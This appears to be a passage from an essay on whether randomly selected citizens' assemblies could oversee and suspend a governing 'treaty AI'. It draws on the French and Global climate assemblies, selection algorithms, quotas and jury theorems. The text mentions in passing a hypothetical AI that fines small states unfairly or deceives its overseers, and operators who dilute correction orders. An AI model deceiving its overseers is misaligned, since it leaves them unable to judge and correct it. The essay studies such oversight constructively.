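In February 2021, before parliament debated the bill, about 120 of the members met by video to grade the government. Natura Sciences (2021) reports an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up the proposals, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring the 2030 target closer. The planned change to Article 1 got the best mark, 6.1, and the ecocide measure got 2.7. The members blamed the government rather than the method, since they gave 7.7 to the idea that citizens' conventions improve democracy.

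### How much did France carry out?

At the time of those marks, the government counted 75 measures as implemented and 71 as on the way. The total of 146 covered every proposal that Macron had not openly rejected. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that proposes standing assemblies to oversee advanced AI, gives a lower but still flattering figure of more than 60%, without citing a source. Three other counts distinguish the proposals France adopted as written from those it changed.

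| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or changed | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| European Alternatives, two years after the convention | 12% (18 proposals) | 70% (105) | 17% (26) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The last row comes from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which traced the proposals over the longest period. European Alternatives is a civil-society group. No count in the table reaches 60% unless it includes proposals that the government altered. Vergne's claim is therefore defensible if "implemented" means that France did something along the lines of the proposal, but wrong by a factor of three or more if it means that France did what the members asked.

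The count also depends on when it is made. Courant was judging a bill still before parliament, along with decisions the executive had already announced. He listed a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg among the bold ideas left out of the bill. But France had put a weight tax in its budget law, starting in 2022 with cars over 1,800 kg, and it lowered the threshold to 1,600 kg in 2024. Someone counting in 2025 could reasonably call that proposal implemented in a modified form.

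The tally also depends on what counts as one proposal. The experts' table from February 2021 had categories for measures that the government had implemented, partly implemented, very partly implemented, replaced with something else, taken to the European level or not implemented. One proposal, to limit the advertising people see without choosing to, had parts in five of these categories. The experts rated its ban on junk mail as implemented, although the bill only offered a three-year trial in towns that volunteered. A stricter reader could have rated the trial as a refusal.

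These totals give every proposal equal weight. A school committee on sustainability counts as much as the compulsory renovation of buildings, which would cut far more emissions. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation, so the measures it left out or softened were often those that would have forced somebody to change. According to European Alternatives, the High Council for the Climate, an independent advisory body, complained in 2021 that several measures in the bill covered too small a share of emissions.

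A measure that matches a proposal may also owe nothing to the convention, since a government can pick out the proposals it already meant to carry out. Averchenkova and colleagues give some evidence that this wasn't all the French government did. A number of the proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention began, and the government responded more to those with more detail. Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the convention had more influence than most people assume, which seems fair, though influence is much weaker than the power to decide.

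### The end-of-life convention

From December 2022 to April 2023, the 184 citizens in France's second national convention considered a narrower question, whether the country's rules on end-of-life care were adequate. About three-quarters of those who voted favoured allowing some form of assisted dying, and Macron promised a bill by the end of summer 2023.

The bill arrived in April 2024. Deputies were still debating it in June when Macron dissolved the National Assembly, and the bill lapsed. Olivier Falorni, a deputy who had campaigned on the issue for years, introduced a new one in March 2025. Deputies passed it in May 2025, February 2026 and June 2026, according to Boursorama's *Fin de vie* (2026). But the Senate rejected it three times and a joint committee failed to agree on a compromise, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi*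 (2026). The French constitution lets the government give the National Assembly the final decision, and deputies adopted the law on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241.

The Constitutional Council received five challenges to the law, including one from the prime minister. On 14 August it upheld the law with three reservations. According to La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir*, two of them widen the right of pharmacists and some private institutions to refuse to take part, and the third requires doctors to take account of a legal guardian's views. Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron* (2026) reports that the law was published on 19 August, more than three years after the convention's vote. Nobody can use it yet because the government still has to issue decrees, and 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target.

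The law follows the convention's main conclusion but not all of its preferences. The largest group of members, about 40%, wanted patients to choose between taking a lethal substance themselves and having someone else administer it. The law requires patients to take the substance themselves unless they are physically unable to. Deputies had narrowly voted to allow the choice, then reversed that vote after several colleagues threatened to withdraw their support, according to Tahiti Infos' *Fin de vie* (2026). Everyone at the convention also wanted better palliative care. Deputies unanimously passed a separate bill on that in February 2026, but took out a right to palliative care that patients could have enforced in court.

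The end-of-life convention had a better outcome than the climate convention, without a referendum. Its one central yes-or-no question was harder to weaken than 149 proposals, and a majority of deputies already leaned towards yes. Even so, the result depended on elections, Falorni's persistence and which chamber had the last word, none of which the convention controlled.

### What dependence would mean for correcting an AI

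Even officials who accept an assembly's advice can be slow to act on it. The Irish abortion recommendation took 13 months to reach a referendum, and the French end-of-life recommendation took 40 months to become law. These delays were tolerable in that they only left the existing law in force, though they harmed people who needed the change. If an assembly found that the treaty AI was fining small states unfairly, the AI would keep issuing new fines while ministers considered the report.

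The other danger is dilution, and some orders are easier to dilute than others. Officials could not easily pretend to have obeyed an order to suspend an AI, because it is fairly easy to check whether the AI has stopped. They would have much more room to pretend if the order were to treat small states more fairly, since the operator could adjust one formula, leave the rest alone and report the correction as implemented, much as the French government did with its advertising ban.

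The French members could meet again to grade the government's response, which many assemblies never get to do. They gave it 3.3 out of 10, but the mark had no consequences. Neither Ireland nor France has given an assembly a binding vote like that of Michigan's commission. An assembly overseeing an AI would need a second vote that has consequences, for instance under a rule that the AI stays suspended until the members accept the change.

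## What did the 2021 Global Assembly and its successors show?

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, organised by civil-society groups, was the first citizens' assembly with members from the whole world. It met online in late 2021, and its members, who came from 49 countries and territories, wrote a declaration for COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Nobody there had a duty to answer them, whereas the Irish and French assemblies could expect a reply because a government had called each of them.

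Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly in detail in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. Nicole Curato, the lead author, chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre at the University of Canberra was a founding partner. Someone filed a misconduct complaint about these ties, and a preliminary external assessment found no case to answer. The evaluation is critical enough that the ties don't seem to have softened it much. A bigger limitation is that the team interviewed only 13 members, mostly people in difficult circumstances, so the interviews are good evidence of what could go wrong but not of how often it did.

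### Two lotteries with a host in between

In July 2021, a computer program picked 100 points on the world map, favouring places where more people live. China and India got 18 points each, the United States got five, and 38 countries and territories got one each. With only 100 points, luck mattered a lot. Singapore got a seat, while Japan and Mexico, each with about twenty times as many people, got none. Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands also got none, although climate change threatens them more than most.

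The organisers then looked for a local organisation near each point to act as a "community host". Each host had to find four to six candidates living within 200 kilometres. The pool had 675 people, so some hosts must have found more than six. A second lottery chose one person for each point, so that the group would match the world's population by age, gender, education and opinion on climate change.

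The members closely matched the organisers' targets. Half were women, and 32% had never attended school or had left before they were 12. The share who did not think climate change was a global crisis was also 32%, compared with 33% in the UN survey that the organisers used as their target.

The weak point was how hosts found candidates. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, but some members told Curato and colleagues that they knew their host from work or a language course, and others called their host a friend. The hosts' reasons were understandable. Pandemic lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors in many places, a host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite random people to a political event online. But if a host fills the pool with six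 acquaintances, one of them will get the seat, however fair the final draw is. In an assembly with the power to stop an AI, someone could easily use this weakness to seat a friendly member.

### Getting people into the room

Members met for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December. Each session lasted three hours. Members mostly worked in groups of four to six with a facilitator and a notetaker, and everyone met together on Saturdays. The members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed an interpreter.

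The organisers planned for 100 members and, according to their own report, Global Assembly (2022), 99 took part and 98 stayed to the end. That is remarkably high retention for an online meeting that ran for more than two months, and the hosts deserve much of the credit. They lent members tablets and microphones, kept their offices open late for those with no internet at home, and explained the material before sessions. One host bought new clothes for a member who felt badly dressed for the camera.

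Some members also made great efforts to take part. A woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a Central African conflict zone asked the interpreter to come to their home, because going out would have broken a curfew. The organisers allotted each member US$600, or about $9 an hour. Some had to spend it on equipment or a safe place to connect, while others could join from a laptop in their kitchen.

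The assembly showed that people with little schooling or a poor internet connection can take part in a worldwide assembly if someone nearby helps them. But those members depended heavily on one person. The same host might recruit a member, translate the reading, provide the internet connection and hand over the money. Curato and colleagues heard of isolated cases in which members never received their pay or a host kept their expenses. Members had no independent board to complain to.

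This dependence may also have inflated the share of survey respondents who found the experience valuable, which was 97%. The surveys were in English, and hosts translated them for roughly 60% of members, so many people gave their opinion of the assembly through the person who had invited and paid them. Most of them probably did enjoy it, since the interviews, which the researchers conducted in members' first languages, were also positive.

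Interpretation caused problems in the discussions too. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that a man interpreting for a Hindi-speaking woman was giving opinions she had not expressed. An observer saw interpreters reduce long personal stories to a single sentence. Hosts had to find the interpreters, and the organisers had no common standard for choosing them. Several members felt that English speakers were more confident and dominated the conversation.

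### More like a class than a debate

Members learned a lot but argued very little. Several compared the assembly to a classroom, with the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. The experts mostly appeared in recorded videos, and members could question them only in one plenary session, which had two experts. Facilitators had no authority to answer members' questions about the videos, so some went unanswered. One facilitator thought members often just repeated the text they had received.

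Politeness also kept some disagreements out of the discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal power plant on their island but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. This would be a serious problem in an assembly reviewing the treaty AI, because members would have to discuss whether the AI had treated particular countries unfairly with people from those countries in the same group.

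Almost a third of the members said when recruited that climate change was not a global crisis, but nobody denied climate change in the discussions the evaluators studied. Curato and colleagues suggest that many members had known too little to give a meaningful answer. Others may have changed their minds or kept their doubts to themselves. Choosing members for an opinion did not bring that opinion into the discussion, and the same could happen if organisers reserved seats for people who distrust a governing AI.

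The discussion of ecocide was among the most substantial that the evaluators observed. Members wanted laws against it, but their groups hardly examined whether such laws would work. The members mostly appealed to fairness, which few people would oppose. An assembly that treated a proposal to suspend the AI this way could vote for it without asking who would do the AI's job in the meantime.

### Who set the agenda

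According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, a committee of nine experts chose the question members had to answer: how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. The committee also prepared the information booklet and advised on which experts members would hear.

It focused on what the world could do in the next five years, which pushed aside ideas such as "degrowth", the deliberate shrinking of rich economies. Members barely discussed such ideas. They also said little about adapting to climate change, which is urgent for many poorer countries but had received little attention from the committee. Curato and colleagues suspect that the committee's choices help explain these gaps, but they can't prove it, because members might have ignored degrowth anyway.

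Six of the ten people who ran the Global Assembly were based in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia, while 85% of members came from the developing world. Several facilitators did not know why the organisers had chosen certain topics or what would happen to members' comments. East Belgium's permanent council, which picks its own subjects, gives randomly chosen citizens more control over the agenda than the Global Assembly did.

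### What happened in Glasgow

Members approved an interim text of the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021) on 30 October and presented it in Glasgow on 1 November. They approved the final version on 18 December, five weeks after the conference ended. Its seven points include enforcing the Paris climate agreement, legal protection against ecocide, and support for poorer countries as they change their energy systems.

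The organisers were good at getting attention from important people. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed the project, and Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, spoke at the launch of the declaration. The assembly featured in seven events at the conference, but none was part of the negotiations. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy.

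The organisers had expected institutions to ignore the recommendations and had put more effort into publicity. They also had little experience of climate diplomacy. Even a sympathetic negotiator would have struggled to use the declaration, because the assembly was asked a broad question and gave broad answers. France's 149 climate proposals were specific enough for people to argue about how many the government had carried out, which would be impossible with a demand that equity be a core focus.

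One of the declaration's seven points was partly met. It called for adding the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In July 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised that right without changing the Universal Declaration. But the UN Human Rights Council had already recognised it on 8 October 2021, one day after the Global Assembly's first session, so the Global Assembly's members can't have started the move to recognise it.

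### From one assembly to a permanent one

The organisers want a permanent global citizens' assembly by 2030, with more than 10 million people taking part each year. At least 90% of the members who answered a survey wanted the assembly to become a permanent part of global decision-making. *Where next for global climate deliberation* builds on the 2021 experience to explore how such a body could strengthen citizens' voices in climate negotiations and counter vested interests.

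Some of the original organisers, including the Iswe Foundation in Britain, later promoted a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly and saw COP30, held in Brazil in November 2025, as an opportunity for it. But national delegations still made the decisions at COP30, and they had no more legal duty to respond to an assembly than they had in Glasgow.

The closest thing to a successor on AI is a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Iswe Foundation. It calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. It focuses on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 for governments and others to discuss AI, not to regulate it.

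By the end of July 2026, the campaign had launched a whitepaper, reported on events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next UN dialogue. It had also scheduled workshops for September, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign has not announced a worldwide assembly of its own.

A community assembly may also be quite different from a citizens' assembly. In 2021 the Global Assembly encouraged anyone to organise a community assembly with the same learning materials, and about 1,300 people from at least 41 countries took part. These events lasted three to eight hours and did not use a lottery. If the AI version follows the same model, it could collect useful opinions from places that AI companies rarely hear from, but its organisers could not claim that the participants represented everyone else.

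### What public institutions add

The European Citizens' Panels show how much easier this work becomes with a public institution's support. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has run them since December 2022. A typical panel has about 150 randomly chosen people from the 27 member states, who meet over three weekends, usually two in Brussels and one online. Professional interpreters cover all 24 official languages, so members don't rely on a local host to find an interpreter. The Commission pays for travel and accommodation, and its officials explain the policy under discussion.

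The panels also have a clear recipient for their recommendations, the Commission. The first panel considered food waste, and its recommendations accompanied the Commission's July 2023 proposal for binding reduction targets. That is much closer to law-making than an event alongside COP26. Still, the Commission had promised such targets in 2020, before the panel existed, so it is hard to know what the citizens changed. The Commission also chooses the topics and can reject any recommendation.

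Money and an interested institution can therefore largely solve the problems of interpreting, travel and getting a reply. The EU also has advantages that the world as a whole lacks. Its members share a legal system with courts that can enforce decisions, and people there can generally criticise their own government without going to prison.

### What a binding worldwide assembly would need

A worldwide assembly with override power would first need a legal mandate. The countries that signed the treaty could agree that the treaty AI stops issuing fines when the assembly votes to suspend it, without further approval from ministers. They would also have to set out in the treaty who can call the assembly, who must give it evidence and which court settles disputes. The Global Assembly had none of this, or even a right to a written reply.

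Secure funding would be almost as important. The Global Assembly's organisers raised US$972,535 in 2021, mostly from charitable foundations, against a target of $1.2 million. The Scottish government gave £100,000. All the funders agreed to have no influence over the assembly, but a foundation could still end an assembly by withdrawing its money. Dues from the treaty's members would be steadier, though countries often pay the UN late, and a country that had just lost a vote would have a motive to pay late. A reserve covering several years would help, as would a guaranteed minimum like the one in Michigan's constitution.

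Access and protection look harder to provide. China, Russia, Iran, Syria and Cuba together had 23 of the 100 places in the 2021 lottery, and any assembly that allocates seats by population will have many members from countries where political discussion is dangerous. Curato and colleagues identified the members they interviewed only by region, and withheld some interviewers' names because they would have revealed the members' countries. Those members had only discussed climate change, in an assembly with no power. If the treaty AI had fined a member's government, voting to keep the AI running could look like treason at home.

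A secret ballot would hide how members voted, but not what they said in an online meeting that police could be watching. Flying everyone to a neutral country for a few weeks would make the discussion safer, but members would still have families at home and would have to go back. The assembly could leave out countries that refuse to guarantee members' safety, but the people of those countries would live under the AI's decisions too, and leaving out China alone would exclude more than a sixth of humanity.

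Governments could also keep their citizens out of a vote on the AI without threatening anyone, by leaving an application for official approval unanswered. In 2021, some regional organisers in authoritarian states had to take legal advice on how to pay local hosts, because approval for this kind of online activity takes at least a year.

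## Can a few hundred people represent eight billion?

With a perfect lottery, a few hundred people could mirror humanity about as well as they could mirror France, because a random sample's accuracy depends on its own size and hardly at all on the population's. Small groups would still often get no seat, and luck could decide a close vote. A bigger problem in real lotteries is that most people decline the invitation.

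### A perfect lottery

Suppose a computer could draw *n* people from the whole of humanity, giving everyone an equal chance, and that everyone drawn agreed to serve. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, each draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so the whole assembly misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a group of 80 million people (1% of humanity) and an assembly of 100, that probability is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If humanity consisted of 100 groups of that size, the assembly would leave out about 37 of them on average.

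Votes work in a similar way. Suppose 45% of humanity would favour dissolving the treaty AI if they heard the evidence. An assembly of 100 would have 45 supporters on average, typically give or take about five, so about 13% of assemblies would have a majority for dissolution. An assembly of 1,000 would have 450 on average, typically give or take about 16, so a majority for dissolution would be very unlikely.

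| Chance that... | 100 members | 300 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| a group with 1% of humanity gets no seat | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| a group with 0.1% of humanity gets no seat | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| a majority votes to dissolve when 45% of humanity favours it | 13% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| a majority votes to dissolve when 49% of humanity favours it | 38% | 34% | 25% |

As the second row shows, a small country such as Laos, with about eight million people, would have no member in nine out of ten assemblies of 100. If the complaint is that the treaty AI fines small states too heavily, hardly any of the people affected would have a vote on it, though the assembly could call them as witnesses.

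A 13% risk of error may be tolerable for a suspension, because a later assembly can lift it. Dissolution is permanent, so it needs a stricter rule. One option is to require 60 votes out of 100. If 45% of humanity favours dissolution, the chance of a mistaken yes falls to about 0.2%. But if 55% favours it, the assembly would approve it only 18% of the time. Another option is to draw two separate assemblies of 100 and dissolve the AI only if both vote for it. The chance of a mistaken yes is then about 2%, and if 55% of humanity favours dissolution, both assemblies would still approve it two times out of three. The second option looks better, particularly if the AI stays suspended between the two votes.

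All these figures treat the members' votes as independent, but members spend weeks talking to one another, so the assembly may be equivalent to a smaller random sample. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each table of five follows its most persuasive member, and that persuasiveness has nothing to do with opinion. The 100 members then amount to 20 independent votes, and the 13% becomes 25%. This is not an argument against discussion, which can also correct mistakes.

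### The people who say yes

Even the first draw, which decides whom to invite, rarely gives everyone an equal chance. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisers in the Nordic countries can use a central population register. In Britain and the United States they use postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and households that don't speak English, among others. Germany has good registers, but each municipality keeps its own, and organisers have to petition each municipality whose register they want to use.

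The organisers of Germany's national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities and still give every resident an equal chance of an invitation. In a country of 84 million, that chance is 1 in 4,200. Many municipalities refuse to let organisers sample more than about a tenth of their residents. A village of 100 people, whose proportional share is a fraction of one letter, can receive ten letters if its chance of being picked is 1 in 420. Each resident then has a 1 in 4,200 chance overall. Earlier organisers had relaxed some of their conditions, but Gölz and colleagues found ways to meet them all. A worldwide lottery would need a similar method, including in countries with no reliable population register. The 2021 Global Assembly avoided the problem by leaving local hosts to find candidates.

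Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households and got about 1,700 volunteers. A low response does no harm if the people who accept are like the people who don't, but a small difference in willingness to accept can reverse a vote. Suppose 45% of humanity favours dissolving the AI, and 4% of those people accept an invitation, compared with 3% of everyone else. Supporters of dissolution then make up 52% of the volunteers. Without a quota to correct this, a random 100 volunteers would vote to dissolve the AI 63% of the time, and a random 1,000 would do so 91% of the time. A larger assembly is more likely to get the wrong result because it matches the skewed pool of volunteers more closely.

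Quotas make a panel match the population on the traits organisers choose, but they can't be relied on to do so for other traits. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested this with climate concern. They drew panels of 40 in several ways from 1,151 UK survey respondents and compared each panel's mix of views with that of the whole group. With no quotas, about 3.8 of the 40 seats on average would have had to go to someone with a different level of concern for the panel to match the group. Quotas on seven demographic traits left the figure at 3.8, and adding a quota on political party only lowered it to 3.6, although party and climate concern were clearly related. A quota on climate concern itself cut it to 1.4.

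The panels came from the same people they were compared with, so the test measured only how much a panel can differ from that group by chance. It does not show how well demographic quotas would correct a skewed pool of volunteers. Quotas would help to the extent that the missing views correlate with age, education or another trait the quotas cover, which may not be true of attitudes to AI.

### Resemblance and equal chances

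Each added quota tends to make the volunteers' chances less equal, as it did for the graduates in the earlier example, and with six or seven traits the differences can be extreme. De Azevedo and Gölz compared several selection methods on 47 real lotteries, and in at least half of them some volunteer was certain or almost certain of a seat under every method. This happens when, for instance, only one volunteer can fill a place that the quotas require.

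The best-known method for limiting the inequality is Leximin. *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies*, by Flanigan and colleagues, presented it in *Nature* in 2021. Leximin chooses a lottery over panels that meet the quotas, making the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible. It then raises the next-lowest chance as far as it can without reducing the first, and continues up the list. There are too many valid panels to list, so the software starts with a few and finds the best lottery among them. It then keeps adding panels that improve the result until it finds no more. Organisers can turn the outcome into a numbered list of, say, 1,000 panels and pick one in public with a lottery machine.

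Leximin gives the volunteers least likely to be chosen a much better chance than the method the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of such lotteries, used before. In the 47 lotteries, the median of the lowest chance given to any volunteer was 5.2% under Leximin and 0.1% under the older method. It was 0.8% under De Azevedo and Gölz's method, which gives every valid panel the same chance.

Leximin's weakness is that it draws from a short list of possible panels. De Azevedo and Gölz removed one trait at a time from the quotas and checked how often the resulting panels would have met the missing quota anyway. For many traits, none of the panels on Leximin's list did. Panels from the maximally random method did better. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a hybrid that aims to give each person the same chance of selection as Leximin does but is otherwise as random as possible. Its panels contained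 about 10% more distinct combinations of traits than Leximin's.

The hybrid seems the best choice for an assembly on a governing AI, since organisers can't know in advance which unlisted trait will divide people. But it is slow, and produced results for only 48 of 86 lotteries within the time limit. The simpler method works for more lotteries, but every one it failed on had quotas on at least eight traits. A world assembly could easily need that many, with region, language and religion added to the usual traits.

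Some members then drop out, and the panel no longer matches the quotas. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with insecure housing and those with the least education left more often than others. Organisers usually keep alternates ready, and some draw an entire duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day.

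Assos and colleagues instead estimate from past assemblies how likely each member is to leave. Their program simulates 300 possible sets of departures and chooses the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. If the estimates are right, half as many alternates as members can restore the quotas as well as choosing freely from all the remaining volunteers. Tests on the actual dropouts from three American assemblies gave mixed results. The full method seemed to do best in one, while a simpler version that treats everyone as equally likely to leave did best in the other two. One of those two had lost only a single member.

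The method has two drawbacks for an assembly with override power. It picks alternates by calculation instead of by lot, which gives up some of the fairness the first lottery was designed to provide. It also assumes that members leave independently. That is reasonable for illness or childcare, but a government that cut off the internet or forbade its citizens to take part would remove all of a country's members together. Alternates from elsewhere could not make up for losing every member from China or India. A world assembly would need alternates from each large country who live outside it, or a rule that postpones the vote.

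### Sending members up from local assemblies

A worldwide assembly could also draw its members from local ones. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which cities or regions that already have assemblies join to form a larger one, whose members are drawn by lot from the smaller ones. Those larger assemblies can join in turn, and the paper suggests that a global assembly could grow this way.

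Such a lottery can still give everyone an equal chance. Suppose ten million people sign up in one region and 90 million in another, and every assembly has 100 members. Someone in the small region has a 1 in 100,000 chance of joining the regional assembly, which sends ten of its 100 members to the joint assembly, so their overall chance is one in a million. Someone in the large region has only a 1 in 900,000 chance of joining the regional assembly, but it sends 90 of its 100 members, so their overall chance is also one in a million.

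Halpern and colleagues also want each region to get at least its proportional share of seats, rounded down, so that an unlucky draw can't leave a large region with almost no members. They proved that all of this is possible when the assemblies form a simple hierarchy, such as city, state and country, and each person belongs to one city. For more complex arrangements, where people can also join assemblies on topics that interest them, they have a partial proof and a simulation. Their program found a suitable lottery for all but 15 of 6,400 invented networks of assemblies.

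A world lottery with a quota for each region could guarantee the same shares, so the advantages of a federation are practical. Organisers would not have to recruit from scratch, members would arrive with some experience, and each would have colleagues at home who could explain the global assembly's decisions. In an assembly of 100, a country with 0.1% of the world's people would still be guaranteed no seat, because its share rounds down to zero. Small island states could form a regional assembly first, which would be guaranteed a seat if they had 1% of the world's people between them.

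The losses may be larger. Each country's share of seats depends on how many people sign up, so a country where many register would get more seats than an equally populous one where few do. A country without a local assembly would get none, so a government could exclude its citizens by preventing one from forming. The scheme also has no separate quotas for age, sex or education, so if every local assembly has too many graduates, the global one will too. Halpern and colleagues themselves ask who would set up, run and pay for all these assemblies. A single world lottery with regional quotas looks safer for a body that has to be able to stop an AI. Where local assemblies already exist, they could help find volunteers.

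### Which traits do people want an assembly to mirror?

Organisers choose quotas mostly from custom and the available census data. Kalayci and colleagues instead asked members of the public who would better represent them. In their first survey, 1,151 respondents each chose between invented assembly members in ten pairs, five for an assembly on various issues and five for one on climate change. Each profile listed gender, age, ethnicity, disability, education, region and type of area, plus political party for the general assembly or level of climate concern for the climate assembly. In a second survey, 576 people each judged ten pairs for a climate assembly, with both party and climate concern in the profiles. Each trait had a 50% chance of matching the respondent's own, independently of the others, so the researchers could separate the traits' effects.

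Political party mattered most for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when the profile left out party, and second most when the profile included it. Age and region generally came next, while disability and type of area had smaller effects. In the second survey, a simple model using only the seven demographic traits predicted 60% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding party and climate concern raised that to 69%.

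Demographic traits still mattered, and more to some people than to others. For the general assembly, respondents under 30 chose someone from another age group 21 percentage points less often than someone from their own. Women chose someone of another gender 12 points less often than someone of their own, and men 5 points less often. The researchers treat these comparisons between groups as exploratory.

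The survey is a reason to add political and topical views to the quotas, but only a weak reason to drop demographic traits. Respondents judged which individual would represent them, and they may want something different from a whole panel. One doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability should count in choosing a representative, but still wanted those groups to be present. Respondents were also instructed to look for someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns, which may have encouraged them to value resemblance. When respondents to the second survey were asked what else would help, the most common kind of answer, from 27 people, was about qualities such as listening and openness, which no census measures. All the respondents lived in the UK, and its parties are unfamiliar to most of the world. It is a separate question whether resemblance of any kind gives an assembly the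 right to decide.

### Should attitude to AI be a quota?

For an assembly on a governing AI, the counterpart of climate concern is attitude to AI, and there is a good case for a quota on it. People who love or fear the technology have more reason to volunteer than people who rarely think about it, and the test with climate concern suggests that other quotas could easily miss this imbalance.

However, a quota on the decision itself would be a mistake. Reserving 45 seats for people who wanted to dissolve the AI and 55 for people who didn't would stop luck from distorting the starting balance, but it would give whoever ran the survey behind those numbers great influence over the result. A six-point error in the survey could give the assembly a starting majority for dissolution. The quota would also encourage members to see themselves as delegates for the opinion that got them their seat. A quota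 based on a broader question, such as how far people trust AI systems to make public decisions, leaves members more room to change their minds, because someone can distrust AI in general and still conclude that the treaty AI has done its job well.

Someone would have to measure this, because no census does. The AI's developer, governments that have paid fines and the assembly's own secretariat all have an interest in the answer. The treaty AI might be the cheapest way to interview people in hundreds of languages, but it should have no part in choosing its own judges. The least bad arrangement is probably for several independent survey organisations in different regions to ask the same published questions every year. Organisers would use the most recent results from before the complaint against the AI, so that neither side could commission a survey to suit its case.

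Surveys in many languages will still disagree by a few points, so the quota should be a range. If they find that 30% to 38% of people distrust AI in public decisions, an assembly of 100 could have 30 to 38 such members. Volunteers would also have to report their own attitude, which, unlike age or address, can't be checked against a document. As at the Global Assembly, choosing members for a view doesn't ensure that anyone will voice it.

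## Could ordinary people tell whether a governing AI needs correcting?

Ordinary people could probably judge about as well as anyone else whether a governing AI's conduct is acceptable. It is harder to tell whether the AI has malfunctioned or deceived its overseers, because that is a question of fact, and an assembly's answer can only be as good as the evidence it receives.

The operator of the treaty AI might say, for example, that small states pay heavier fines because they report their emissions late. If lateness isn't the real reason, the members could be applying sensible values to a false explanation.

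### The case for a large group

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for trusting a group with a factual question. It assumes that the members are choosing between two answers, one of them correct, that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that one member's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and that this likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

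The chance that exactly *k* out of *n* members are right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is each member's chance of being right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. If each of 101 members has a 60% chance of being right about whether the treaty AI has a fault, about 61 will vote correctly on average, typically give or take five. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for a group of 11. But if each member has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

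The political theorist Hélène Landemore made a different argument in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013), one that depends more on discussion than on counting votes. People with different backgrounds notice different things, so a varied group can solve a problem that several experts who think alike cannot. Her example is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror knows from a rough childhood how people hold a switchblade, and another has noticed the marks of spectacles on a witness's nose. In the treaty assembly, a fisherman from a Pacific island might know why his country's fuel records always arrive three months late.

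Landemore draws on a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In it, simple programs search a ring of 2,000 numbers for a high one, each using its own set of step lengths. When one program can't find a higher number, the next carries on from there. Ten programs picked at random beat the ten that did best alone by about two points out of 100, because the best ones searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places.

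The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that this model supports much weaker conclusions about people than its admirers draw. The model assumes that every program recognises a higher number as soon as another program finds it, which is its most doubtful assumption when applied to judging an AI. Members of an assembly may hear the correct explanation of the AI's behaviour and not recognise that it is correct. Rost also points out that Landemore's argument concerns minds that work in broadly the same way, and that nobody has settled whether it extends to an agent with different kinds of abilities.

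### One briefing, many votes

The weakest assumption in Condorcet's theorem is that members make independent mistakes. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but they have all read the same information kit and heard the same witnesses. A misleading kit will push most of them towards the same wrong answer.

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) describe a group whose members see only a shared body of evidence. Each member is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the best interpretation of the evidence. When the evidence is misleading, that interpretation is wrong, so adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

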